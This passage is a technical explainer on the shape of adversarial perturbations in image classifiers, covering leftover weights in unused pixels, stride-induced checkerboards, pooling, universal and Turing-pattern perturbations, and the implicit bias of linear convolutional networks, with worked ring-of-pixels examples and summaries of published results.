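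This second theorem requires far more unused directions than hidden units, with ℓ at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For a 224 by 224 pixel image with half its pixels unused, that allows at most 43 hidden units. The guaranteed perturbation can also be long. If a quarter of the units respond and have an output weight that favours the wrong class, the bound on its length is 64 times the image's score. With a score of 1, this bound is shorter than a typical image only if the image has more than about 4,000 pixels. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a technical limitation of their proof. The gradient result doesn't need this condition, so it is more informative for networks of ordinary size.

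In *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, Skycak illustrates this informally by training a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST and drawing its weights as images. The network classified digits properly, but the weights looked like random noise. When he instead averaged the training images, weighting each by how strongly it activated a given unit, the results looked much more like what he had expected a digit detector to respond to. His explanation is that training had refined the weights within the small subspace of digit images and changed them little outside it.

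### How to remove the leftover weights

There are two simple ways to shrink the noise. One is to start with smaller weights, since the leftover part of the gradient is proportional to their initial size. The other is weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. With a penalty of strength λ, each training step multiplies the weights in unused directions by 1 − ηλ, and nothing in the data pushes them back. After T steps they have shrunk by a factor of

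(1 − ηλ)^T

Weight decay can take a long time to shrink the leftover weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, they still have 61% of their initial size after 10,000 steps, but only 0.7% after 100,000. In a short training run, weight decay may therefore barely change a picture of the perturbation.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network. They used MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, and random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in a 784-dimensional space. After training, they attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool, both when the attack moved only in the unused directions and when it could move in any direction. They had almost no effect on attacks confined to the data's subspace. This fits the derivation, because only the unused directions depend entirely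 on the initial weights.

### Blank pixels that are not zero

Whether a blank pixel counts as unused depends on how the researcher prepares the images. Many training pipelines subtract the dataset's average brightness from every pixel, so black pixels have a negative value instead of zero, and the weights connected to them change during training.

In the four-pixel example, subtracting the average brightness of 0.25 turns image A into −0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, and B changes in the same way. Starting from the same initial weights, training now ends at 0.15, 1, −1 and −0.15. The weights of both blank pixels have gone up by 0.05. They change by the same amount because all blank pixels have the same value within each image, so the learned part of the gradient is uniform across them. This part adds a flat tint to the perturbation, not stripes or other structure, and the tint disappears if the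 coefficients of the training images add up to zero.

Subtracting a separate average for each pixel, by contrast, leaves a pixel that is black in every image at zero. It also sets a constant grey background to zero, so the weights on those pixels no longer change during training. The same images and network can therefore produce perturbations with different backgrounds, depending on which average is subtracted.

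### Images that fill the frame

In ordinary photographs, nearly every pixel varies from one image to the next. A combination of such images can be large anywhere in the frame, so the derivation does not predict a localised perturbation. Even for MNIST, it barely constrains the perturbation's shape inside the area the digits cover. With tens of thousands of training images and only 784 pixels, a combination of digits can form almost any pattern there.

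Photographs can still leave some directions almost unused. Melamed and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, the numbers are 86 and 153. Since CIFAR-10 images have no permanently blank border, the directions with little variation must be patterns across many pixels. The theorems apply only approximately here because they require completely unused directions, but leftover weights in these patterns would add a spread-out component to the perturbation.

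### Can shifted training images replace weight sharing?

If centred training images keep the perturbation in the centre, shifted images should move it elsewhere. Suppose the four-pixel unit trains on white and black dots at every position, with targets of 1 for white and −1 for black. Each image changes one weight, and all four weights end up at 1. Training uses every pixel, so none of the initial weights remain. The shortest l2 perturbation for a white dot now darkens every pixel by 0.25.

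This is the equal-weight classifier that Singla and colleagues derived for translation-invariant networks, but here it comes from the data, without weight sharing. They note that training a translation-invariant network is similar to training a fully connected one on all shifted copies of the images.

A network with many units could instead use separate units for separate positions, so that a dot activates only the units near it. The gradient passes only through active units, so the perturbation could stay local even though the network recognises dots everywhere. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure* describes something close to this arrangement of units, but not its effect on perturbations.

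*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that fully connected networks trained on artificial classification tasks developed units that each responded to a small region of the input. Together these regions covered the whole input, and the units' weights resembled convolutional filters.

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, looked for such structure in a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. After training, they removed the 30% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and repeated the process many times. The surviving weights of a unit tended to lie close together in the image, and similar patterns appeared at different positions.

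Pellegrini and Biroli's main experiments used unshifted images, but in an additional one they shifted every image by a random 0 to 31 pixels in each direction, and pixels that left one side wrapped around to the other. Accuracy on the original images was lower, and the best network kept about 8% of its weights, compared with about 1% without shifts. The surviving weights still formed stripes and patches, with various orientations and spacings. Regular stripes can therefore arise in the first layer of a fully connected network, but these appeared after pruning and with a very large dataset. In the unshifted experiments, the local structure vanished when the researchers used much less data.

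Locally connected networks are closer to convolutional ones, since they lack only the weight sharing. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) points out that many translations of the same image could teach such a network to use similar filters everywhere, but that training on enough of them may take a lot of computation. In *Learning in the Machine* (2019), Ott, Linstead and colleagues tried this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, comparing convolutional networks with locally connected ones of the same design. They shifted the training images randomly by up to a chosen percentage of their width and height. The table shows the accuracy on MNIST, where the shifted test digits moved by up to 25%.

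| Largest shift in training | Convolutional, original digits | Locally connected, original digits | Convolutional, shifted digits | Locally connected, shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| 10% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 83.8% | 81.3% |
| 30% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 96.1% |

Without shifted training images, the convolutional and locally connected networks both failed on most shifted digits. Weight sharing didn't help the convolutional network, probably because both networks end in fully connected layers instead of global pooling. When the training images were shifted by up to 30%, both networks recognised almost all of the shifted digits. On CIFAR-10 the locally connected network also improved, but its best accuracy on shifted images was 68%, compared with 74% for the convolutional network.

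Ott and colleagues also measured how much the filters at different positions differed. The filters grew further apart during training if the images were not shifted, and became more alike with larger shifts, though never identical. Rotating the images did not have this effect, and adding noise had it only weakly and at very high noise levels. Training on shifted images can thus produce approximate weight sharing in a network that already has small filters.

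The results of Pellegrini and Biroli and of Ott and colleagues concern weights and accuracy; neither group measured adversarial perturbations. A network can recognise shifted digits even if its perturbations don't spread or repeat. To find out whether they do in a fully connected network, someone would have to train one on shifted stripes and attack it.

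## Why does the pattern repeat in a convolutional network?

A convolutional network is exactly translation invariant if it has circular padding, skips no positions and ends in global average pooling. Its input gradient then follows a simple rule:

gradient at the shifted image = shifted gradient at the original image

Brightening a pixel and then shifting the image gives the same result as shifting the image first and then brightening the pixel in its new place. The network gives an image and its shifted copy the same score, so brightening the pixel must change the score equally in both. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) proved this rule in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* for every symmetry that preserves the length of an image, including circular shifts.

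Shifting a uniform grey image does not change it. If the network is exactly translation invariant, shifting the gradient at that image cannot change the gradient either, so it must have the same value at every pixel. Exact translation invariance alone therefore predicts a uniform change in brightness, not stripes.

The rule also limits what an attack can do to the stripe images of Benz and colleagues. If vertical stripes run from edge to edge, shifting the image up or down does not change it, so the gradient must be constant along each column. An attack that starts from the image and only follows gradients therefore keeps every column constant and can never produce a horizontal stripe. Yet Benz and colleagues describe stripes in the direction of the opposite class. Something in their network or their attack must have broken the symmetry, such as skipped positions, the edges of the image,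 a random starting point or rounding errors.

### Gradients that repeat because the network skips positions

Most convolutional networks use strides, so they are invariant only to some shifts. Singla and colleagues note that a network with circular padding and global pooling is invariant to shifts by any multiple of P, where P is the product of all its strides. On a uniform image, the gradient must then repeat every P pixels in each direction, but it can vary freely within each P-by-P block. Five layers with a stride of 2 give P = 32, so the gradient repeats seven times across an image 224 pixels wide.

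Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a small example. They take an image of 16 by 16 pixels, all with the value 1, and apply a filter of 2 by 2 pixels with a stride of 2. The filter has the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. The score is the sum of all the outputs. Because the filter never overlaps its previous position, each pixel meets only one of the four weights, and that weight is its gradient. The top left corner of the gradient looks like this:

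```
 1   1   1   1
 1  -1   1  -1
 1   1   1   1
 1  -1   1  -1
```

With a stride of 1, every pixel would meet all four weights and the gradient would be 2 everywhere.

*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) traces such checkerboards to backpropagation. The backward pass through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, which also produces checkerboards when networks use it to enlarge images. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in two common ResNets. Their 1×1 filters with a stride of 2 use only a quarter of the positions, on a fixed grid, and pass no gradient to the rest.

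A network doesn't seem to need the checkerboard to classify well. Herdt and colleagues replaced all strided convolutions except the first with a smoother way of shrinking the feature maps, and trained the replacements to imitate the original layers. The gradients in the hidden layers became smoother, while the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet50 fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. They studied gradients as explanations of a network's decisions and did not attack the modified networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial perturbations become smoother too.

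Regular grids do appear in adversarial perturbations. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, attacked two networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. For one of them, ICNet, they averaged the frequency content of the perturbations over 2,975 images and found energy in a regular grid of frequencies. Nearly every attacked image had the same grid, which changed little with the attack's strength or number of steps.

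A pattern with a fixed period has its energy at evenly spaced frequencies, so strides could produce a grid in the frequency spectrum. But ICNet also processes each image at three resolutions, and the resizing could leave its own traces.

*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports weaker signs of the same effect in image classifiers. Adding up the perturbations for 1,000 noisy copies of an image produced faint checkerboards. Stronger noise made them clearer but changed their period. Strides allow several periods, since a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels also repeats every 32, but they do not explain why the period would change with the noise. The paper suggests a link to checkerboard artefacts but does not identify the cause.

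### One filter on a ring of eight pixels

Stripes can also arise without any stride. Take a row of eight pixels and join its ends to form a ring, so that there are no edges. A filter with the weights (1, −1) subtracts from each pixel the value of its right-hand neighbour. On a uniform background its responses depend only on the perturbation δ:

rᵢ = δᵢ − δᵢ₊₁

Suppose the network squares the eight responses and adds them up, and the attacker wants the highest possible score with an l2 budget of 1.

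If K is the matrix of this convolution, the score is

‖Kδ‖² = δᵀ(KᵀK)δ

K is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. KᵀK is also circulant, with 2 on the diagonal, −1 for each of the two neighbours and zeros elsewhere.

Circulant matrices treat sinusoids in a special way. A shifted sinusoid is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, and a convolution only adds up shifted copies of its input. A sinusoid therefore leaves the filter as a sinusoid of the same frequency, and only its height and position change. No energy moves between frequencies, so the total score is the energy at each frequency multiplied by a gain for that frequency. For the filter (1, −1), a wave with m cycles around the ring has a gain of 4 sin²(πm/8):

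| Cycles around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |

The attacker has one unit of energy and does best by putting all of it into the frequency with the highest gain. The best perturbation is therefore a wave of that single frequency around the whole ring. In this example, its values alternate between 0.354 and −0.354, and its score is 4.

The filter determines how wide the stripes are. With the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the highest gain is at two cycles, where two light pixels alternate with two dark ones. The repetition follows from the circulant matrix and does not require a filter that favours fine detail.

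This result is consistent with the rule about uniform images. At a uniform image the gradient of this score is zero everywhere, and therefore uniform, so an attack that starts exactly there has no direction to move in. But any random noise in the starting point contains a little of every frequency. Each gradient step with a step size of 0.5 multiplies the part at each frequency by 1 plus its gain, so the alternating part grows by a factor of 5 and the part with three cycles, the next fastest, by 4.41. After 20 steps the alternating part has grown 12 times as much as the part with three cycles, and after 40 steps about 150 times as much.

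Shifting the alternating pattern by one pixel reverses its sign, and the reversed pattern also scores 4. Translation invariance requires the network to give both versions the same score, but it doesn't require the pattern to be flat.

### Adding up evidence or taking the maximum

Most networks apply a ReLU to their responses instead of squaring them. The ReLU replaces negative responses with zero before the network pools over positions. The table compares three networks that use the filter (1, −1) on the ring. Every perturbation has an l2 norm of 1.

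| Perturbation | Squares, summed | ReLU, summed | ReLU, global maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels equally brighter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel brighter | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One local edge (0.71, −0.71) | 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Alternating over four pixels | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternating over all eight pixels | 4 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

All three networks are exactly translation invariant, but only the two that sum over positions give the highest score to the pattern that covers the ring. With global max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response, the local edge scores twice as much as the alternating pattern, because a second edge adds nothing and the attacker does better to concentrate the budget on one. The repeated pattern therefore comes from summing evidence over positions, and translation invariance alone is not sufficient to produce it. Average pooling has the same effect as summing, since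 it divides every sum by the same number of positions.

The nonlinear function also matters, because without it the network would add up the raw responses. Each pixel would then enter the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum would be 0 for every perturbation. Theorem 1 of Singla and colleagues covers this case, in which only the mean brightness can affect the output.

Spreading the perturbation over more pixels raises the score more in the summing network with a ReLU than in the one with squares. With squares, an alternating pattern over n pixels that doesn't go all the way round scores 4 − 2/n, so a short run of stripes already gets most of the maximum score. With a ReLU, the score is √n, which keeps growing as the pattern gets longer. On a ring of 224 pixels, the alternating pattern would score 15, while the local edge would still score 1.41.

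Max pooling removes the reward for repetition only when it covers the whole image. Many convolutional networks use max pooling only over small windows and combine the results later. On the ring, taking the maximum in each pair of neighbouring positions and adding the four results still gives 2.83 for the alternating pattern, because every pair contains one positive response, and 1.41 for the edge.

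*Out of the Black Box* (Ouarti and Carmona, 2018) showed that eight well-known trained networks add up evidence in something like this way. Ouarti and Carmona cut a patch out of a photograph, such as a piece of a cat, and placed it on a black image at whichever of 16 positions gave its class the highest probability. They then kept adding copies of the patch as long as the probability rose. For all eight networks and every class they tested, at least one extra copy raised the probability.

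At some positions, extra copies of the patch lowered the probability. In one network, moving a single patch changed the probability by a factor of up to 3,769. Real networks sum evidence, but they weight some positions more than others.

### Why the dots give a flat perturbation and the stripes do not

For the white and black dots, theory predicts a flat perturbation against the convolutional network, while Benz and colleagues found striped perturbations when the classes were a vertical and a horizontal stripe. The two dots differ in mean brightness, so the network can use that to separate them. Stripes of equal width have the same mean brightness, so a translation-invariant network has to tell them apart by some nonlinear measure.

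Benz and colleagues say their images differ in the orientation of the stripe, which suggests that the stripes were equally wide. If one stripe were wider, the network could tell the images apart by brightness instead of orientation. Anyone repeating the experiment can check for this by averaging the pixels of each image.

A simple nonlinear classifier illustrates what an attacker can do with a network that has no such shortcut. It adds up the squared differences between horizontally neighbouring pixels, subtracts the squared differences between vertically neighbouring pixels, and labels the stripe vertical if the result is positive. This classifier is exactly translation invariant if the image wraps around at its edges.

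Let the background be 0.5 and the stripe 0. Each of the 224 rows crosses two edges with a squared difference of 0.25, so the image with the vertical stripe scores 112. The attacker has to bring this down to 0, and the options below ignore the fact that a pixel cannot be darker than black:

- Draw a horizontal stripe as dark as the vertical one. If it is 28 pixels wide, the l2 norm is 39.6.
- Make the rows alternately lighter and darker by 0.024, or about 6 of the 255 steps between black and white. The l2 norm is 5.3.
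- Combine faint alternating rows with a slight blurring of the vertical edges. This is the shortest perturbation that works, with an l2 norm of about 4.5, and three quarters of its energy is in the alternating rows.

Faint stripes over the whole image can thus fool the network with a much smaller perturbation norm than one strong stripe in the middle. The faint stripes resemble the pattern that Benz and colleagues found, although their trained network needed a perturbation with a norm of 12.55 and certainly used more than two filters.

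The gradient rule applies to this classifier too. An attack that starts exactly at the image and follows the gradient can only fade the vertical stripe. The attack reaches the threshold when the stripe is gone, at a norm of 37 for a stripe 28 pixels wide. Adding a little noise at the start lets the horizontal stripes grow, and the attack then succeeds with a much smaller norm.

### Do single waves fool trained networks?

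The ring has one filter and one layer. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) extended the argument to stacks of convolutional layers with many filters, assuming circular padding and no nonlinear functions between the layers. The leading singular vector of the whole stack is the input change that, for a given l2 norm, changes the output most. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that if every layer has a stride of 1, the stack's singular vectors can all be single waves, with a separate strength for each colour channel. The same holds with batch normalisation, and with skip connections, which add the input of some layers to their output.

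For a layer with stride s and an image N pixels wide, the singular vectors can mix waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s. On the ring of eight pixels, a stride of 2 can mix a wave of zero cycles with a wave of four, which gives a pattern that repeats every two pixels. This pattern is the one-dimensional version of the checkerboard in Herdt and colleagues' example.

The theorems describe how much the features change, not whether the network's answer changes. Tsuzuku and Sato also warn that the linear approximation may be poor for deep networks, so they tested waves on trained networks. For each network and dataset, they tried waves of every frequency on a small batch of images, selected the one that changed the most answers, and added it to all the images. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's answer changed, first with random noise and then with the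 wave. The largest change to any pixel was 10/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 30/255 for the others.

| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4 / 12.5 | 11.4 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 83.7 | 12.6 / 56.9 |
| SVHN | 3.1 / 64.9 | 5.2 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 8.1 / 82.3 | 6.8 / 72.2 | 5.4 / 50.7 |
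| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 / 83.4 | 26.4 / 93.7 | 25.9 / 95.8 | 22.5 / 72.3 |

On the CIFAR datasets, a single wave was several times as effective as noise for every network. On MNIST, it had almost no effect on three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that digits are so easy to recognise that one wave does not disturb the networks much.

One wave used for all images and four different networks on ImageNet changed 35% to 50% of the answers with a limit of 10/255, compared with 8% to 12% for noise. The best universal perturbations from earlier work, which mislead a network on most images but require access to a model and its training data, reached 46% to 65%. The highest frequencies were not the most effective on ImageNet.

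Tsuzuku and Sato trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on the smaller datasets to find out whether the sensitivity comes from the architecture or the images. In most cases the network was not especially sensitive to any group of frequencies, and waves changed fewer of its answers. Since the images were the same, they alone cannot explain why convolutional networks are so sensitive to waves. But the networks differ in filter size, depth and pooling as well as weight sharing, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The researchers also tested only waves they had chosen in advance, so the results do not show what the fully connected network's worst perturbation looks like.

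Tsuzuku and Sato also computed perturbations with the fast gradient sign method, an ordinary attack that isn't designed to target particular frequencies, and measured their frequency content. Most of the energy was at the frequencies to which the network had been most sensitive in the wave test. Each perturbation combines many of these frequencies, so it need not look like regular stripes.

Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the greater resistance of LeNet and DenseNet to max pooling, which their theory does not cover. This explanation is doubtful because VGG networks normally use max pooling too, yet a wave changed 72% and 96% of the VGG network's answers on the CIFAR datasets. The ring also gives no reason to expect max pooling over small windows to help much.

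### Patterns from the layers of a trained network

Instead of choosing waves in advance, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, let the network determine the pattern. They picked a hidden layer and used its Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each unit in the layer changes as each pixel changes. For a layer with only one unit, this is just the input gradient. They then looked for one perturbation that changes the layer as much as possible on a batch of 64 images at once:

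maximise the sum over the images of ‖J(x)ε‖_q^q, with the l-infinity norm of ε fixed

Here ε is the perturbation, J(x) is the Jacobian at image x, and ‖·‖_q^q is the sum of the changes in all the units, each raised to the power q. The algorithm, a version of the power method, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Jacobian and its transpose, rescaling it after each round. Much the same process turns noise on the ring into stripes.

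The resulting patterns were regular and resembled edges. With pixel changes limited to 10 out of 255, the best pattern for each network changed 60% of VGG-19's answers on 50,000 ImageNet images, 52% of VGG-16's and 44% of ResNet50's. The pattern computed for VGG-19 also changed 60% of VGG-16's answers, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. The most effective patterns tended to come from layers near the input. Khrulkov and Oseledets noted that the patterns look like the images that most strongly activate early edge-detecting units, and suggested that the patterns work by filling the image with false edges.

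Raising the exponent q moves this method from summing responses toward taking their maximum, because a higher q gives more weight to the strongest responses. An infinite q would count only the strongest one. On the ring with an l2 budget, the local edge does better than the alternating pattern once q exceeds about 2.6. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10 and still obtained patterns that cover the whole image, because their l-infinity limit lets every pixel change by the full amount regardless of how much the others change. Under such a limit, the alternating pattern does better on the ring for every finite q.

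The spread of these patterns is therefore evidence about the budget more than about the network. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) uses the same method but limits how many pixels can change, which rules out a pattern over the whole image. But no budget forces a pattern to repeat, so the repetition needs another explanation.

Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, offer one that closely follows the derivation for the ring. With q = 2, each round of the algorithm replaces the perturbation by

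sign(JᵀJ ε)

where JᵀJ is summed over the batch. In a single image, some ReLUs are active and others are not, so JᵀJ varies from place to place and is not a convolution. Averaging over many images evens out these differences. If each unit is active equally often at every position, the average for the first layer is just a multiple of the filters' own KᵀK, as on the ring. For deeper layers, Tursynbek and colleagues also assume that activity in different layers is independent and that the correlation between two positions depends only on the distance between them.

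The algorithm then applies the same convolution repeatedly and keeps only the sign of each pixel. This is a known way to generate Turing patterns, the regular spots and stripes that Alan Turing derived in 1952 from a model of reacting and spreading chemicals.

The explanation predicts that deeper layers should give patterns with larger features, because they combine more convolutions. Tursynbek and colleagues found this when they attacked each of the first 15 layers of VGG-19. The explanation also predicts that the particular images should matter little, and even a batch of white images gave nearly the same pattern. The team then generated Turing patterns with a simple filter not taken from any network. Random patterns of this kind changed 45% to 53% of the answers of three ImageNet networks. This shows that such patterns are effective, but it doesn't test the explanation of what causes them.

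The averaging also suggests that clear repetition should appear in universal perturbations, where the differences between images cancel out, and on plain backgrounds like those in the stripe experiment, where a filter receives the same grey input almost everywhere. In a single photograph, each region activates different units, so the convolution that the attack effectively applies changes from one region to the next, and the perturbation can change with it.

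## Is the cause weight sharing, small filters or the data?

Ordinary convolutional networks have both weight sharing and small filters, so comparing them with fully connected networks cannot show which of these two features shapes a perturbation. Training also affects the perturbation. Many sets of weights can fit the same images, but training tends to reach one kind of solution, a tendency called its implicit bias.

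Experiments that vary weight sharing and filter size separately suggest that weight sharing and small filters push perturbations towards high frequencies only in combination, and only when the images contain useful fine detail. Repetition seems to work differently, because in theory weight sharing alone can favour repeated patterns, and small filters weaken that effect.

### What training favours in a linear network

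If a network has no nonlinear functions, its layers multiply out to a single list of weights β, one per pixel, and its score for an image x is β·x. The input gradient is β for every image, so the shortest l2 perturbation is always a multiple of β. Both a fully connected network and a convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer can represent any β, so if they learn a different β from the same images, the difference must come from how they train.

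Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved that they do learn different weights. Their networks separate two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. During training the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. In a fully connected network of any depth, they settle on the β that solves

minimise ‖β‖₂ subject to yₙ(β·xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training image xₙ

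For the convolutional network, the condition is the same but the quantity to minimise is different:

‖β̂‖ with exponent 2/L = (Σ |β̂ₖ|^(2/L))^(L/2)

Here β̂ₖ is the strength of frequency k in β, and L is the number of layers. The first L − 1 layers are convolutional, with filters as wide as the image, and the last is fully connected. With two layers, the penalty is the sum of the strengths. With more layers, the exponent falls below 1 and the penalty increasingly favours weights with few frequencies.

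Convolutions never mix frequencies, so β̂ₖ is a product of L factors, one per layer. Gradient descent on this loss favours solutions in which the squared weights of all the layers have a small sum. For a product of size |β̂ₖ|, the sum of squares is smallest when all L factors are equally large, and it is then L·|β̂ₖ|^(2/L). Adding this up over all frequencies gives the penalty in the formula. In a fully connected network the smallest sum is L·‖β‖₂^(2/L), which depends on β only through its l2 norm, so depth does not change which solution is favoured.

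Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed proportions. For more than two layers, they proved only that training reaches a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be the best solution. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) derives the same penalty with fewer assumptions, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

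### An edge on a ring of eight pixels

Take a ring of eight pixels again and train on two images, an edge (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) and its negative. The formulas give these weights:

| Network | Learned weights β | l2 norm of β | Sum of frequency strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 1.78 |
| Convolutional, two layers, full-width filter | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

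Both networks give the edge a score of 1. The fully connected network's weights are zero away from the edge, while the convolutional network's weights form stripes around the whole ring. An l2 attack perturbs the input in the direction of the weights, so the perturbation is localised for the fully connected network but spread out and repetitive for the convolutional one.

The stripes come from the way weight sharing affects training. They cannot come from an ability to recognise the edge everywhere, because this convolutional network is not translation invariant. Moving the edge by one pixel changes its score from 1 to −1, which puts it in the wrong class.

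The penalty favours using few frequencies, but not high ones in particular, and the training images determine which are used. With two layers and a single pair of opposite images, the learned weights contain only the frequency that is strongest in the image. For the edge, that is the fastest alternation, and for a bright bar two pixels wide, it is the zero frequency, so the learned weights are flat.

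Which network is harder to fool depends on how we measure the perturbation. To bring the edge's score to zero, an l2 attack needs a perturbation of length 0.71 against the convolutional network and 1.41 against the fully connected one. If we instead measure a perturbation by the strength of its strongest frequency, the convolutional network is more robust, because the attack needs 0.71 against it and 0.56 against the fully connected one. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, showed more generally that, under the conditions of Gunasekar's theorem, training a two-layer linear convolutional network leads to the classifier that best withstands attacks limited by their strongest frequency.

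### Small filters keep the weights more local

Filters as wide as the image are rare in practice, and Gunasekar and colleagues warned that narrower ones could change the result. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) derives the penalty for two-layer linear networks with filters of any size. One-pixel filters give the same plain l2 penalty as a fully connected network, full-width filters give the sum of frequency strengths, and other sizes give a penalty in between. For grey images, the number of filters doesn't change the penalty.

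For the edge on the ring, a filter of two pixels leads to the weights

0, 0, −0.17, 0.5, −0.5, 0.17, 0, 0

They extend only one pixel further on each side than the fully connected network's weights. The network shares its filter across all positions, but there are no stripes around the ring.

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved bounds that show how much filter size matters for larger images. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a flat pattern contains one frequency and a single dot contains all of them. If both have the same l2 norm, the penalty on the flat pattern is 1/32 of the penalty on the dot with full-width filters, but a third of it with 3 by 3 filters. The preference for a few frequencies therefore remains with small filters, but is far weaker.

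This makes the implicit bias of linear networks a doubtful explanation for repeated perturbations in ordinary convolutional networks. Deeper networks combine small filters into larger ones, which should strengthen the effect, but these theorems don't cover deeper networks. Summing evidence over positions, as in the ring example with ReLU and average pooling, doesn't require large filters or a particular outcome of training.

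### Varying weight sharing and filter size separately

Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, took the result for linear networks as their starting point. They proposed that weight sharing and small filters together make a network learn high-frequency features, and that perturbations have high frequencies as a result. They later published an extended version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024). Their four kinds of network cover every combination of the two properties:

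| | Same weights at every position | Separate weights at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Small filters | Convolutional | Locally connected |
| Filters as large as the image | Full-width convolutional | Fully connected |

The networks had one or three hidden layers, with or without ReLUs. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Caro and colleagues attacked the trained networks mainly with PGD and computed the frequency content of the perturbations. For CIFAR-10, they ran 1,000 attack steps on each of the 10,000 test images, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

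The spectra were compared by their half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of a pattern's energy lies. A higher half-power frequency means finer detail, but it does not measure how far the pattern spreads or whether it repeats.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, perturbations had a higher half-power frequency in convolutional networks with small filters than in those with full-width filters. Perturbations in locally connected networks with filters of the same small size had clearly less energy at high frequencies than those in the convolutional networks. These two designs were intended to differ only in weight sharing, so this comparison is the most direct evidence that small filters alone are not enough to cause the effect.

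MNIST and Fashion-MNIST did not follow this pattern. In the earlier version of the paper, the MNIST spectra did not differ between the architectures. Caro and colleagues attribute this to the images, which contain little high-frequency information useful for classification. An architecture can therefore make a network more likely to use fine detail, but only if that detail helps to classify the images.

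They also varied the filter size from 3 by 3 to 32 by 32 pixels, using greyscale CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. The smaller the filter, the larger the share of energy at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. In the text, they apply this result to perturbations too, but they label the published curves as the networks' weights.

### Do the perturbations contain only a few frequencies?

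The earlier version also reports norms of the perturbations' spectra on CIFAR-10. Dividing the sum of the frequency strengths by their l2 norm gives a rough measure of how many frequencies share the energy, starting at 1 for a single frequency.

| Network | Linear, one hidden layer | Linear, three hidden layers | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 24.4 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Full-width convolutional | 21.5 | 15.5 | 19.7 |
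| Convolutional with small filters | 26.9 | 26.8 | 27.0 |

The networks with full-width filters behave as Gunasekar's theorem predicts. Their perturbations contain fewer frequencies than those of the fully connected networks, and the difference grows with depth. With small filters, the perturbations spread their energy over slightly more frequencies than those of the fully connected networks. So the bias toward few frequencies that the theorem describes does not seem to extend to the convolutional networks people normally use, at least not on photographs.

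### A signal hidden at chosen frequencies

Perturbation spectra are only indirect evidence of what a network has learned, so Caro and colleagues added a hidden signal to every CIFAR-10 image in both the training and test sets. The signal was a random pattern, different for each class and confined to a band of low, medium or high frequencies. A network that learned to detect these patterns could classify every image correctly without using the objects.

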